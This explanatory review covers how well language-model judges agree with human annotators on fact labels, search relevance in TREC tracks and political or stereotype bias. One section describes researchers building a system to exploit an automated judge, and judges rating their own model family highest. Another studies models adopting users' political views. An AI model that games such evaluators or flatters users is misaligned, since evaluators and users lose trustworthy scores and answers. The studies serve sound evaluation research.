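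A judge that labelled every claim in such a set correctly would disagree with the experts about 40% of the time, and the low agreement would look like a fault in the judge. Adding more experts is hardly practical, because few people know each topic well enough and a single claim can take hours to check.

Huang and colleagues instead let models challenge the labels. A model that disagrees with a label must submit evidence, and an expert decides whether that evidence is better than the existing justification. After four rounds with increasingly capable models, the experts' accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. Some of the gain may come from looking at the same claims again, but its size suggests that experts are better at settling a dispute than at checking a claim from scratch.

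However, the labels now depend partly on the models the benchmark is supposed to test. If a model's output persuades an expert to accept a wrong answer, similar models will later score well for repeating it. The hidden tests offer some protection, because their answers were fixed before any model's answer was used to challenge a label.

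## Grading relevance

Papers use the word "relevance" for three properties. A retrieved document is relevant to a query if it is about what the person searched for. A passage is useful if it helps that person find the answer. An answer is relevant if it addresses the question. In the ibuprofen example, the medicine's leaflet and an article on the history of research into ibuprofen and the stomach are both relevant documents, but the article isn't useful because it wouldn't tell the customer whether to eat first. An irrelevant answer can come from a relevant document, as the chatbot's sentence about storage did.

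Most of the evidence on relevance judges concerns retrieved documents, because search researchers have labelled them in large numbers for decades. The main source of labels is the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run every year since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the process. Research groups run their search systems on the same queries, NIST pools the top results from each system, and human annotators, called assessors, grade the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. The grading usually takes a team of six trained contractors two to four weeks, which gives organizers a strong incentive to automate it.

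### Graded scales and merged grades

In TREC's Deep Learning tracks, which ran from 2019 to 2023, assessors graded passages as irrelevant (0), related (1), highly relevant (2) or perfectly relevant (3). Ordinary Cohen's kappa treats a one-grade difference the same as a three-grade difference, so researchers often merge the grades into two groups before calculating it.

The choice of groups makes a large difference. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) had OpenAI's o1 model explain a sample of labels and condense the explanations into a rubric. Llama models then used the rubric to grade other passages. The table shows kappa between these models and people. The last two rows are for usefulness.

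| Annotated set | All four grades | 0 against 1–3 | 0–1 against 2–3 | 0–2 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 2019 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| TREC 2020 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| LLMJudge (from TREC 2023) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| THUIR | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| QRef | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The same TREC 2019 labels give a kappa of 0.25 or 0.46, depending on how the grades are grouped. Merging 0 and 1 probably works best because judges tend to be lenient at the bottom of the scale. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found that a Gemini judge often graded irrelevant passages as partially relevant, which no longer counts as a disagreement once 0 and 1 are merged. Merging doesn't always raise kappa, because it raises expected as well as observed agreement. On QRef, merging all grades except 0 lowered kappa from 0.12 to 0.08.

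Merging grades can also remove a difference between judges. On the 2019 passages, Balog and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.27 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.20 for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with all four grades. With merged grades, both had a kappa of 0.46. Flash's advantage therefore matters only to a developer who needs all four grades.

The rubric in *TRUE* covers accuracy and usefulness as well as how closely a passage matches the query. A passage that is on topic but false could lose points for relevance, so a low grade from this judge doesn't show whether the passage was inaccurate, not useful or off topic.

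### Item agreement and system rankings

Researchers test automated relevance judges by comparing their labels with people's, item by item, and by checking whether both sets of labels rank a group of search systems in the same order. Many researchers care more about the ranking, because the labels are mainly used to compare systems.

To rank systems, researchers first turn the labels into a score for each system. A common one is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. If $g_i$ is the grade of the result in position $i$, then

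$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{highest possible DCG@}k}.$$

A passage with grade 3 adds 3 points to a system's score for a query when it is in first position, but only 1.5 in third. Researchers average each system's score over all queries, rank the systems once with human grades and once with automated grades, and compare the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$. Without ties, the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings order differently is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.9 means that they order 5% of pairs differently.

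A judge can agree with people on most passages and still rank search systems in the wrong order, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose three search systems each return 100 passages, and people accept 60 from System A, 50 from System B and 40 from System C. One judge accepts all the relevant passages and half of the irrelevant ones from each system. It wrongly accepts 75 passages but ranks the systems correctly, with 80 accepted from A, 75 from B and 70 from C. Another judge is always right about A and B but accepts 25 irrelevant passages from C along with the 40 relevant ones, perhaps because C uses the same model as the judge. It makes only 25 errors but ranks C first, with 65 accepted.

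| | People | Judge with even errors | Judge that favours C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| System B | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| System C | 40 | 70 | 65 |
| Percent agreement with people | | 75% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa with people | | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ with people | | 1 | −0.33 |

The judge whose errors are spread evenly gets a quarter of its labels wrong but ranks the systems correctly. The judge that favours C makes a third as many mistakes but ranks the worst system first. Evenly spread errors still shrink A's lead over B from 10 passages to 5, and random noise can more easily erase a smaller lead.

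Automated judges often agree only modestly with human assessors on individual items but still rank systems much as the assessors do. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for UMBRELA, an open-source judge that uses GPT-4o. Across the five Deep Learning tracks, UMBRELA's kappa with assessors was 0.42 to 0.50 with merged grades. For system rankings by mean average precision, which rewards placing relevant passages early, $\tau$ was 0.85 to 0.95.

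An automated judge can rank systems much as people do on one metric but not on another. When Dewan and colleagues' judge used the larger Llama model, its ranking of systems on the LLMJudge set by nDCG@10 had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.34 for mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends only on the position of the first relevant result.

### The TREC 2025 track

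TREC's 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation tested systems that search a collection of web passages and write an answer with citations. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report that NIST assessors graded passages for 22 of the 105 queries and checked citations for 17. The assessors chose the 22 queries according to their own preferences.

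The queries were several sentences long, so the organisers split each into parts. A query about the social impact of sport, for example, had nine parts, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business influence. GPT-4.1 models drafted the parts and people reviewed them. Assessors gave a passage 0 if it was unrelated, 1 if it was related but too general, 2 if it covered one part, 3 if it covered two or three, and 4 if it covered four or more.

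Automated judges and assessors had low agreement on individual items. In a separate relevance-judging task, the best automated judge had a kappa of 0.21 with the assessors. Its listed agreement was 34%, but this doesn't seem to be the usual share of matching labels, because the overview describes the comparison as pairwise and gives the figure even for judges that used a different scale. It also lists 18% agreement and a kappa of 0.15 for one GPT-4.1 judge. If the 18% were the share of matching labels, the agreement expected by chance would be below 4%, which is implausibly low for a five-point scale. The kappas are easier to interpret, though there is no kappa between two assessors to compare them with.

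Some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. The organisers prompted the judge to lower a grade by one or two points if a passage contained irrelevant extra material, a rule that does not appear in the description of the assessors' scale.

The system rankings matched much better. The organisers combined several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade passages for the same 22 queries. The published nDCG@30 scores of the 46 submitted search runs give a $\tau$ of about 0.92 between the human and automated rankings. The same ten runs top both rankings, but among them $\tau$ is only 0.51, because 11 of the 45 pairs are in opposite order. Six of the ten had human scores within 0.013 of one another, so a second group of assessors might have reordered them too.

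The track also measured how fully the answers addressed the queries. Assessors edited lists of essential facts, and then either people or GPT-4.1 marked which facts each answer contained. All 20 answering systems that people marked scored higher when GPT-4.1 did the marking. The system that people rated best scored 0.39 with human marking and 0.48 with GPT-4.1. This score measures only part of an answer's relevance, since irrelevant extra sentences don't lower it.

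### Judges that agree with one another

Automated judges can agree closely with one another even when they disagree with people. Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues (2026) studied this in *NORMASTCU*, using legal documents from Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 query-document pairs, covering 46 queries, as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant, and produced 3,048 labels. Three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian Sabiazinho-4) graded the same pairs with two prompts each, making six automated judges.

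| Comparison | Kappa (quadratic weights) |
|---|---|
| Auditor with auditor | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Judge with judge | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| Judge with auditor | 0.32 to 0.53 |

The 0.91 compares GPT-5 mini under its two prompts, so it is more a measure of the prompt's effect than of agreement between different judges. But even the two least similar judges agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with any auditor.

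The judges agreed partly because they were all too lenient by the auditors' standard. The auditors labelled 57% to 67% of their pairs irrelevant, while the judges labelled 26% to 52% irrelevant. For 360 pairs, every auditor who graded the pair labelled it irrelevant. The judges labelled 48% to 77% of these pairs irrelevant. Kappa between two judges counts a shared mistake as agreement, and a majority vote among the judges would keep the mistake.

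*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports similar errors. Different models gave inflated scores, often with high confidence, to passages that didn't meet the searcher's need. Passage length and surface wording could also strongly affect the scores.

The auditors' labels are not a perfect standard either. The auditors had no statement of what the searcher wanted, so for the query "rules of procedure", some might accept only the court's own rules, while others might also accept those of its training institute. According to *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026), fuller topic descriptions substantially improve agreement between judges and people. The auditors also saw each document's title and summary and could open the full text, while the judges received only the text, cut short if it was too long. These differences could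 explain some of the gap, but probably not why all six judges were more lenient than all four auditors.

### Rankings and rationales in the legal set

Fernandes and colleagues used each judge's labels to rank 15 search systems and compared each ranking with one based on the auditors' average labels. They follow the evaluation researcher Ellen Voorhees, who treats rankings with a $\tau$ of at least 0.9 as equivalent and those below 0.8 as noticeably different.

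| Score used for ranking | Verdict only | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| Share of top ten that is relevant | 0.79 to 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Share of relevant documents in top ten | 0.77 to 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

The last two scores ignore the order within the top ten, and each query had only about 6.5 documents that were at least partially relevant, so one changed label could move a system several places in the ranking. MRR worked well here but badly for *TRUE*, so developers need to test a judge with the score they plan to use.

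DeepSeek had the smallest average error against people's labels, but GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4 matched the auditors' ranking better by MRR, at 0.94 against DeepSeek's 0.83 to 0.85. Those two models graded more leniently, but their leniency changed the order less than DeepSeek's errors did.

Asking for a rationale before the verdict hardly changed item agreement. The average distance from the auditors' mean score changed by at most 0.02 on the 0-to-2 scale. Fernandes and colleagues still recommend the rationale prompt because it gave more accurate rankings, but the evidence for this is thin. The largest gain by nDCG was DeepSeek's, from 0.81 to 0.92, which amounts to about six of the 105 pairs of systems. GPT-5 mini did slightly worse with a rationale. Eight of the 15 systems were also versions of one word-matching method, BM25, so many of the pairs compared similar systems.

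Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a judge may be a more stable choice than a single human annotator. Two auditors' rankings by nDCG had a $\tau$ of only 0.54 with the reference, well below any judge's, but those auditors had left 99 and 87 pairs unlabelled. The two who labelled nearly everything reached 0.92 and 0.94, at least as high as the best judge, although their labels were part of the reference. The comparison therefore reflects missing labels more than whether a judge can match a careful person.

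### The case for replacing assessors

In 1998, Voorhees showed that assessors often disagree about relevance, but that changing the assessor hardly changes how systems rank in a TREC evaluation. The argument for replacing assessors with automated judges starts from this finding. If one assessor can replace another despite their disagreements, an automated judge that preserves the ranking might replace assessors too.

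An earlier paper by Upadhyay and colleagues used data from TREC's 2024 track and concluded that the automated judge UMBRELA could replace fully manual grading. UMBRELA's ranking of 75 submissions correlated with the human ranking at $\tau$ = 0.89, and having people help with the labels didn't raise the correlation. The 2025 track and the Brazilian set add newer evidence that rankings often stay similar when many labels differ. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) also cites work by Thomas and colleagues in which models labelled documents about as well as TREC assessors and much better than crowd workers.

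Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that a high $\tau$ over many systems is easy to get, because some systems are so weak that any grader would rank them last. Among the top 20 submissions in 2024, $\tau$ fell to 0.51, so the judge and the human assessors ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Researchers usually need to know whether a new method beats the best existing ones, and the judge was much less reliable for that comparison. The $\tau$ of 0.51 for the top ten in 2025 suggests that the problem remains with newer models.

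The evidence about top systems is also incomplete. Assessors had labelled only 27 queries in the 2024 data that Clarke and Dietz used, and close scores are hard for anyone to order. A fair test would also report $\tau$ between two groups of assessors for the same 20 systems, as a held-out human baseline does for labels, because without it we can't tell how much of the reordering is due to the judge.

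Automated judges can also make small differences between systems look more certain than they are. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found that judges' labels often produced statistically significant differences where human labels did not. A researcher relying on such a judge could report an improvement that human annotators wouldn't confirm.

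### Circular evaluation

A more serious objection is that judges and search systems increasingly use the same models. Many search systems have a re-ranker, a model that reorders the first results by predicted relevance. Soboroff points out that a relevance judge makes the same prediction. If the re-ranker and the judge are the same model, the evaluation scores the system against its own predictions.

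Clarke and Dietz's team tested the automated judge by entering a system designed to exploit it. They collected the top passages from 15 of their own preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade and compare them, and submitted the resulting order. The system came fifth in the automated ranking and 28th in the human one.

They also simulated what would happen if every team re-ranked its results with UMBRELA and UMBRELA then graded them. Among the top 60 systems, $\tau$ with the human ranking fell to 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs were in the wrong order. Twelve systems had nDCG scores above 0.95 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human grades.

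Using UMBRELA's labels for both ranking and grading is the worst case. Re-ranking with these labels also consistently improved the systems' scores under human labels, so UMBRELA was finding relevant passages. But once every system used its labels for ranking, they couldn't show which system was better.

Later work found similar effects when the judge and the system were related but not identical. Meng and colleagues turned eight re-rankers from three families into judges and had each one grade all eight and BM25. The judges tended to rate their own re-ranker highest, followed by others from the same family. The judge based on RankLLaMA-7B ranked RankLLaMA-7B first and RankLLaMA-13B second, while the 13B judge did the reverse. Judges from the two families that don't write out reasoning also rated each other's re-rankers above those from Rank1, the family that does.

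Balog and colleagues tested judges on rankings they built directly from the assessors' labels. The table shows nDCG@10 for four ways of ordering the same TREC 2019 search results.

| Ordering | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 re-ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash re-ranker | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Built from human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

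The judge ranked both re-rankers above the ordering built from human labels, which Balog and colleagues call a clear and substantial bias towards systems that use language models. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the human-label ordering gets the best possible human score by construction. That score is also circular, with human labels rather than a model used for both ranking and scoring. A second assessor who disagreed with some of the labels would also score this ordering lower, but the study didn't include one, so we can't tell how much lower.

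The judges' preference for model-based rankers more likely comes from shared criteria for relevance than from writing style, so rewriting the text wouldn't remove it. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals.

### Can a judge recognise a better system?

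Soboroff mainly argues that no system can score higher than the answer key. Suppose four passages are relevant to a query, but the judge marks only three as relevant. A system that puts those three at the top gets full marks. A better system that puts the fourth passage first and two of the others next gets 2/3 for its top three, even though all three are relevant. If next year's model finds relevant passages that this year's judge rejects, the model's score will go down.

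The argument is correct about the highest possible score, but it doesn't rule out fair comparisons below that score. In the earlier example, the judge whose errors were spread evenly across the three systems still ranked them correctly. A judge can rank two systems that are both better than itself, provided its mistakes don't favour the weaker one. The evidence on circular evaluation suggests that this condition often fails when the judge and one of the systems use related models.

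Soboroff acknowledges that human labels also impose a ceiling. If a second assessor's choices were scored as a search system's output, they would not get a perfect score against the first assessor's labels. Soboroff, Clarke and Dietz prefer the human ceiling because search systems exist to serve people. Labels from a person who needed the information would be better still, but TREC assessors usually imagine the need too.

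Relying on human labels can also put new systems at a disadvantage. Meng and colleagues found that assessors had labelled only 71% of the top ten passages from one Rank1 re-ranker on the 2021 queries, compared with 97% for RankLLaMA. Unlabelled passages counted as irrelevant, so Rank1's score was probably too low. An automated judge could label those passages quickly, but it must not favour Rank1.

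Soboroff allows for judges that have more information than the systems they grade, such as judges trained on human labels for the same queries. He also suggests using models to look for assessors' mistakes. Balog and colleagues similarly recommend using judges to reduce assessors' work while keeping human labels as the standard. The judge could grade most passages while people label a sample from every system, with larger samples from the leading systems and from any that share a model with the judge. Comparing the judge's error rates across systems would then show whether its mistakes favour one of them.

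## Grading bias in outputs

Annotators can check a fact against a source and an answer's relevance against the question, but they have no comparable reference for bias. Political bias has no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges, and the word "bias" also covers other faults. These include stereotyping, which attributes a trait to people because of their group; unequal treatment, which handles the same request differently depending on who is involved; and one-sided omission, which leaves out one side's facts or arguments, as an answer about rent caps might.

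Unequal treatment often doesn't show in a single output. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) tested models on pairs of hypothetical conflict scenarios that were identical except that the two countries swapped roles. In one scenario, a country's army recruited about 3,500 children from the other country's communities. Mistral Small 3.2 considered whether this was genocide when Azerbaijan was the aggressor, but didn't mention genocide when Armenia was. An annotator who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to reject it.

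People can disagree about whether a difference between two answers is unfair, even when they see both. In one scenario, a country drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building. Qwen3.5-397B accepted the scenario when Saudi Arabia was the attacker, but when Yemen was, its answer included the objection that Yemen's forces lack the capacity for such a strike. The objection may be accurate, but it casts doubt on the scenario for only one country. Abboud and colleagues count it as unequal treatment. For the related model Qwen3.5-122B, leaving out pairs with such objections lowered the average bias score from 4.96 to 3.27 on a scale from 0 to 15, so about a third of the score depends on whether these pairs are included.

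Stereotypes raise a similar problem. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete "The ___ person was considered pure and sacred" with one of four Indian social groups, and counted "Brahmin" as a stereotype. The completed sentence is also true as a description of traditional beliefs about caste.

### Rating one output on a scale

The simplest design gives a judge one output and asks how far it leans politically. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used this design in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt its user's views. They gave 13 models short news items on US policy questions, with or without a description of the user's political type and a statement of the user's opinion. Three judges scored each response from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right), and the researchers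 averaged the scores.

Three volunteers from Fu and colleagues' laboratory then rated 100 of the responses from −3 to +3. The judges' mean scores and the volunteers' mean ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.626. All 100 responses came from the condition in which the judges agreed with one another least, so the correlation may be higher in other conditions. A single judge would probably correlate less well with a single volunteer than these averages do with each other. Fu and colleagues do not report how well the volunteers agreed with one another, so 0.626 cannot be compared with agreement between humans.

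The correlation also doesn't show whether the judges exaggerate, because it would stay the same if they stretched every lean by the same factor. In a published example, Llama 3.3 70B told a conservative user that stricter air-quality rules "can feel like an unfair burden", then suggested a balance between the environment and local economies. The judges gave this an average score of +8.5, in the band for responses that explicitly put right-leaning values first, though many readers would call it mildly right-leaning.

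Fu and colleagues mainly studied shifts. A shift is a response's score minus the baseline, which is the score of the same model's response without information about the user. Subtracting cancels any constant error in a judge's scores, but the other errors in both scores carry into the shift. That may be why the judges' rank correlations with one another were at least 0.91 for the baseline scores but only 0.38 to 0.76 for the shifts when the user gave both an identity and an opinion. The volunteers rated single responses, so the study did not directly check the shifts against human ratings.

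A judge can also sort outputs into categories. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers gave each news post about the Israel–Palestine conflict one of seven labels, such as "unbiased" or "biased against Israel". Kappa between the researchers was 0.65 to 0.68 before they discussed their disagreements and settled on final labels. Without definitions of the labels, GPT-5 had a kappa of only 0.338 with the final labels, even though judges usually agree more with pooled labels than with individual annotators. Adding the definitions to the prompt improved agreement substantially.

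The models Banik and colleagues tested relied too much on positive and negative words, and often confused a quoted speaker's view with the writer's. They could therefore judge a neutral report to be biased because it quotes a minister's insult. People wrote the posts used in the test, but the models would have the same difficulty with a chatbot's news summary.

### Comparing paired outputs

In *Poli-Bias*, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reads both scenarios and both answers and scores the difference between them. It gives 0 to 3 points on each of five dimensions, for a total of up to 15: loaded wording, the seriousness of the harm, depth of argument, the legal standards applied and who bears responsibility. Claude gave the same total in both orders of presentation for only 44% of pairs, so Abboud and colleagues averaged the two totals.

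Two long answers always differ a little, even without bias. To measure this, Abboud and colleagues reworded the opening line of some prompts without changing the countries. For countries in conflict or political tension, the average score was 2.54 after rewording and 3.78 after swapping the countries, so about two-thirds of the score would have appeared without a swap. It is more useful to compare these countries with a control group of fictional countries and countries without a recent conflict. All seven models scored higher for the countries in conflict or tension, by 0.50 to 2.11 points.

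Two master's students then scored 50 pairs without seeing any judge's scores. Abboud and colleagues drew half of the pairs at random and chose the other half because Claude and a second judge, GLM-4.7, disagreed most on them.

| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | All 50 pairs | 25 random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude with annotators | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4.7 with annotators | 0.33 | 0.66 |

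The random pairs give a better estimate of ordinary performance, because choosing pairs on which the judges disagree guarantees that at least one judge will differ from the annotators. The students still agreed with one another fairly well on the chosen pairs, with a kappa of 0.67, while Claude's kappa with the students was 0.24.

Claude was better at telling which country an answer pair favoured. When Claude and the students both named a country, they named the same one 96% of the time.

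But the students could see the countries' names, so they and Claude might have shared a prejudice about a country. To test for this, Abboud and colleagues replaced the names with "Country X" and "Country Y" in 1,050 answer pairs and removed other identifying clues. Claude's average score fell by 0.25 points for countries in conflict or tension and by 0.05 for fictional ones, so the names had little effect on how much bias it found, but they had more effect on which side it thought the answers favoured. Among pairs involving Israel in which Claude found a favoured side, the share favouring Israel fell from 78% to 50% when the names were hidden. For the United States, it fell from 79% to 54%. The test can't show whether Claude brought its own view of these countries or whether hiding the names removed information that a fair reader would use.

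GLM-4.7 scored all seven models as more biased than Claude did, by 1.5 to 2.2 points, but the two judges ranked the models almost identically (Spearman correlation 0.93).

An earlier check shows why it matters that the students worked blind. Twenty annotators reviewed 1,000 scores from an earlier version of the Claude judge, with its assessment visible, and accepted 80.6% of them. In the blind study, Claude's scores exactly matched a student's only about 45% of the time. The prompts and samples differed, and the blind sample was harder, so the visible assessment can't account for the whole difference. Abboud and colleagues still treat the reviewed labels as inflated and rely on the blind ones for validation.

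### Marking specific features

A judge can instead look for particular signs of bias and mark each as present or absent. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini this way to check for stereotypes in three kinds of open-ended response. Two of the paper's authors labelled 150 responses, 50 of each kind.

| Kind of response | Judge with people (stereotype present?) | Person with person |
|---|---|---|
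| Assigning two people to a higher- and a lower-status role | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Completing a sentence about a member of a group | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Writing a longer comparison or story | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.87 |

These kappas are the highest of any study in this section, probably because the questions are narrow. For the role assignments, the judge only has to identify who got the lower-status role. The comparison with people is unclear because the annotators also labelled each response's type (such as a refusal or an answer with a warning), and Kumar and colleagues give one human kappa per task without stating which label it covers. For response type, the judge's overall kappa with people was 0.84.

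Agreement can vary widely between features. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) labels features in reasoning traces, the text that some models write before their final answer. Two people labelled about 100 traces, and DeepSeek-V3.2 served as the judge. Its kappa with people was 0.64 to 0.84 for four features, including unsupported assumptions about a group, but only 0.30 to 0.46 for two others, one of which was whether the model acknowledged that it might be biased. Ramineni and colleagues dropped two more features because kappa stayed below 0.3. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it may also exclude important signs of bias that are hard for a judge to recognise.

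Omissions are a particular problem for this design because detecting a missing argument, unlike a loaded word, requires knowledge of what a complete answer would contain. Fu and colleagues had their judges flag responses that left out one side's facts. The share of flagged responses rose from 9% to 28% when the user stated an opinion. They report a human check only for the stance scores, so it is unclear how many of these responses a person would also have flagged.

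### What 50 to 150 items can establish

The uncertainty in these checks is large. The table below gives the published intervals for *Poli-Bias*. The other two intervals come from standard formulas, and the one for Kumar and colleagues assumes that half of the responses contained a stereotype.

| Study | Sample | Agreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 100 responses | Correlation 0.626 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
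| Abboud and colleagues, Claude | 25 random pairs | Weighted kappa 0.69 | 0.34 to 0.81 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 150 responses | Kappa 0.79 | 0.69 to 0.89 |

Samples of this size can show that a judge isn't labelling at random or that it is well below people, but not that it is as good as a person. Over all 50 pairs in *Poli-Bias*, Claude's kappa was 0.25 below the students' agreement with each other, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.43. The interval for the random pairs runs from less than half of the students' 0.81 up to 0.81. Under the assumption above, Kumar and colleagues' kappas of 0.79 and 0.87 correspond to about 16 and 10 disagreements in 150 responses, a difference of six labels.

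Small samples are even less informative about whether a judge's errors favour one model or group. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini as the judge and also tested it as one of their seven models. It had the lowest stereotype score in all three tasks that it judged. In one of these, role assignment, it scored 0.07, while the other models scored between 0.35 and 0.98. It never had the lowest score in the four tasks that a simple program scored. GPT-5.4 mini may produce fewer stereotypes in open-ended text, or it may overlook them in its own writing. The 150 responses include only about 21 from each model, seven per task, which is too few to tell.

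Halving the width of Kumar and colleagues' interval would take about 600 responses, and getting the same precision for each of seven models would take about 4,000. Choosing a judge from outside the tested model families, as Abboud and colleagues did, is a much easier precaution.

### The graders at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI rates each output individually for five faults that it defines as political bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the slant of the user's prompt, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing political questions without a valid reason. The test has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. GPT-5 thinking grades the responses. OpenAI checked the grader's scores against reference responses while refining the grading instructions, but reports no figure for agreement with human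 annotators.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political subjects, such as recipes and computer code. If, hypothetically, one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased. The estimate also depends on the cut-off between biased and acceptable responses. OpenAI must have used one, since even the reference responses score above zero, but it doesn't give the cut-off in its post.

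Anthropic defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades each pair for even-handedness and checks whether the responses acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. Anthropic's definition can conflict with OpenAI's, because a chatbot that volunteered its own opinions with equal force on both sides could pass Anthropic's measure but would lose points on OpenAI's.

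Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with each other 85% of the time, and Anthropic concludes that the models were more consistent than people. It doesn't report how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with human raters. The Brazilian legal judges in the previous section also agreed closely with one another, but all were too lenient by the auditors' standard.

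Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance. The six models Anthropic tested had an average even-handedness score of about 90%. If that means each grader passes 90% of pairs, two graders would agree on 82% of pairs by chance, and 92% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.56. In a subsample of 250 prompts, the graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 had passed some pairs in which both sides got helpful answers but one answer had clearly better arguments and evidence.

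Both posts date from late 2025. Anthropic has continued to cover the topic in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, and a 2026 card has a section on political bias and even-handedness. In mid-2026, Abboud and colleagues still cited the 2025 posts for both companies' methods.

### Judges that soften or over-apply labels

A judge of bias often has to label something hateful or strongly partisan, and models may use these labels too rarely or too often. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested this by having three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5, about 7 billion parameters each) label existing sets of tweets.

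| Share of tweets labelled | People | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Hate speech | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |

All three models rated the stance of tweets on abortion as milder than people did, mostly by labelling opposed tweets neutral. Mistral and Qwen2.5 labelled too many tweets as hateful, and Mistral flagged 60% of the harmless ones. Of 500 tweets, Zephyr missed about 68 hateful ones and flagged about 68 harmless ones, so its total matched the human total exactly. It applied the offensive label far less readily, missing 73% of the tweets that people had called offensive.

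Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's share of anti-abortion tweets from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the human figure. Letting the model reason first raised the share to 53.9%, still well below the human figure.

Kotte attributes these errors to social desirability, meaning that training has taught the models to prefer answers that sound acceptable. This is plausible for the harmful labels, but the errors towards neutral may have a simpler cause. Many tweets only imply a stance, and a weak model that misses the implication will choose the neutral label. In the study by Banik and colleagues, BERT and RoBERTa, older models that were not trained to be agreeable, also chose "unbiased" too often. Kotte acknowledges that the three models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Much larger judges may behave differently,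 but they can be checked in the same way, by comparing errors for each label separately.

### Whose judgment counts

Sap and colleagues (2022) reported that annotators' identity and beliefs affect how they label harmful language. Giorgi and colleagues (2025) found that language models' biases in labelling hate speech differ in structure from those of human annotators. Replacing people with an automated judge therefore doesn't settle whose standard should apply.

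The human judgments used as the standard in the studies above came from very few people: three volunteers in a Taiwanese laboratory who rated US politics, two master's students, and two authors who labelled stereotypes for their own paper. High agreement within such a group may only mean that its members have similar backgrounds. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that correlation with human judgments can't validate an automated judge if the human judgments are invalid.

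One alternative is to ask the people who use the models. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which users overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Hall suggests that companies could measure users' perceptions and adjust their models accordingly. This method includes far more people than a laboratory panel, but users may call an accurate answer slanted because they dislike what it implies, and adjusting for this would make the answer less accurate.

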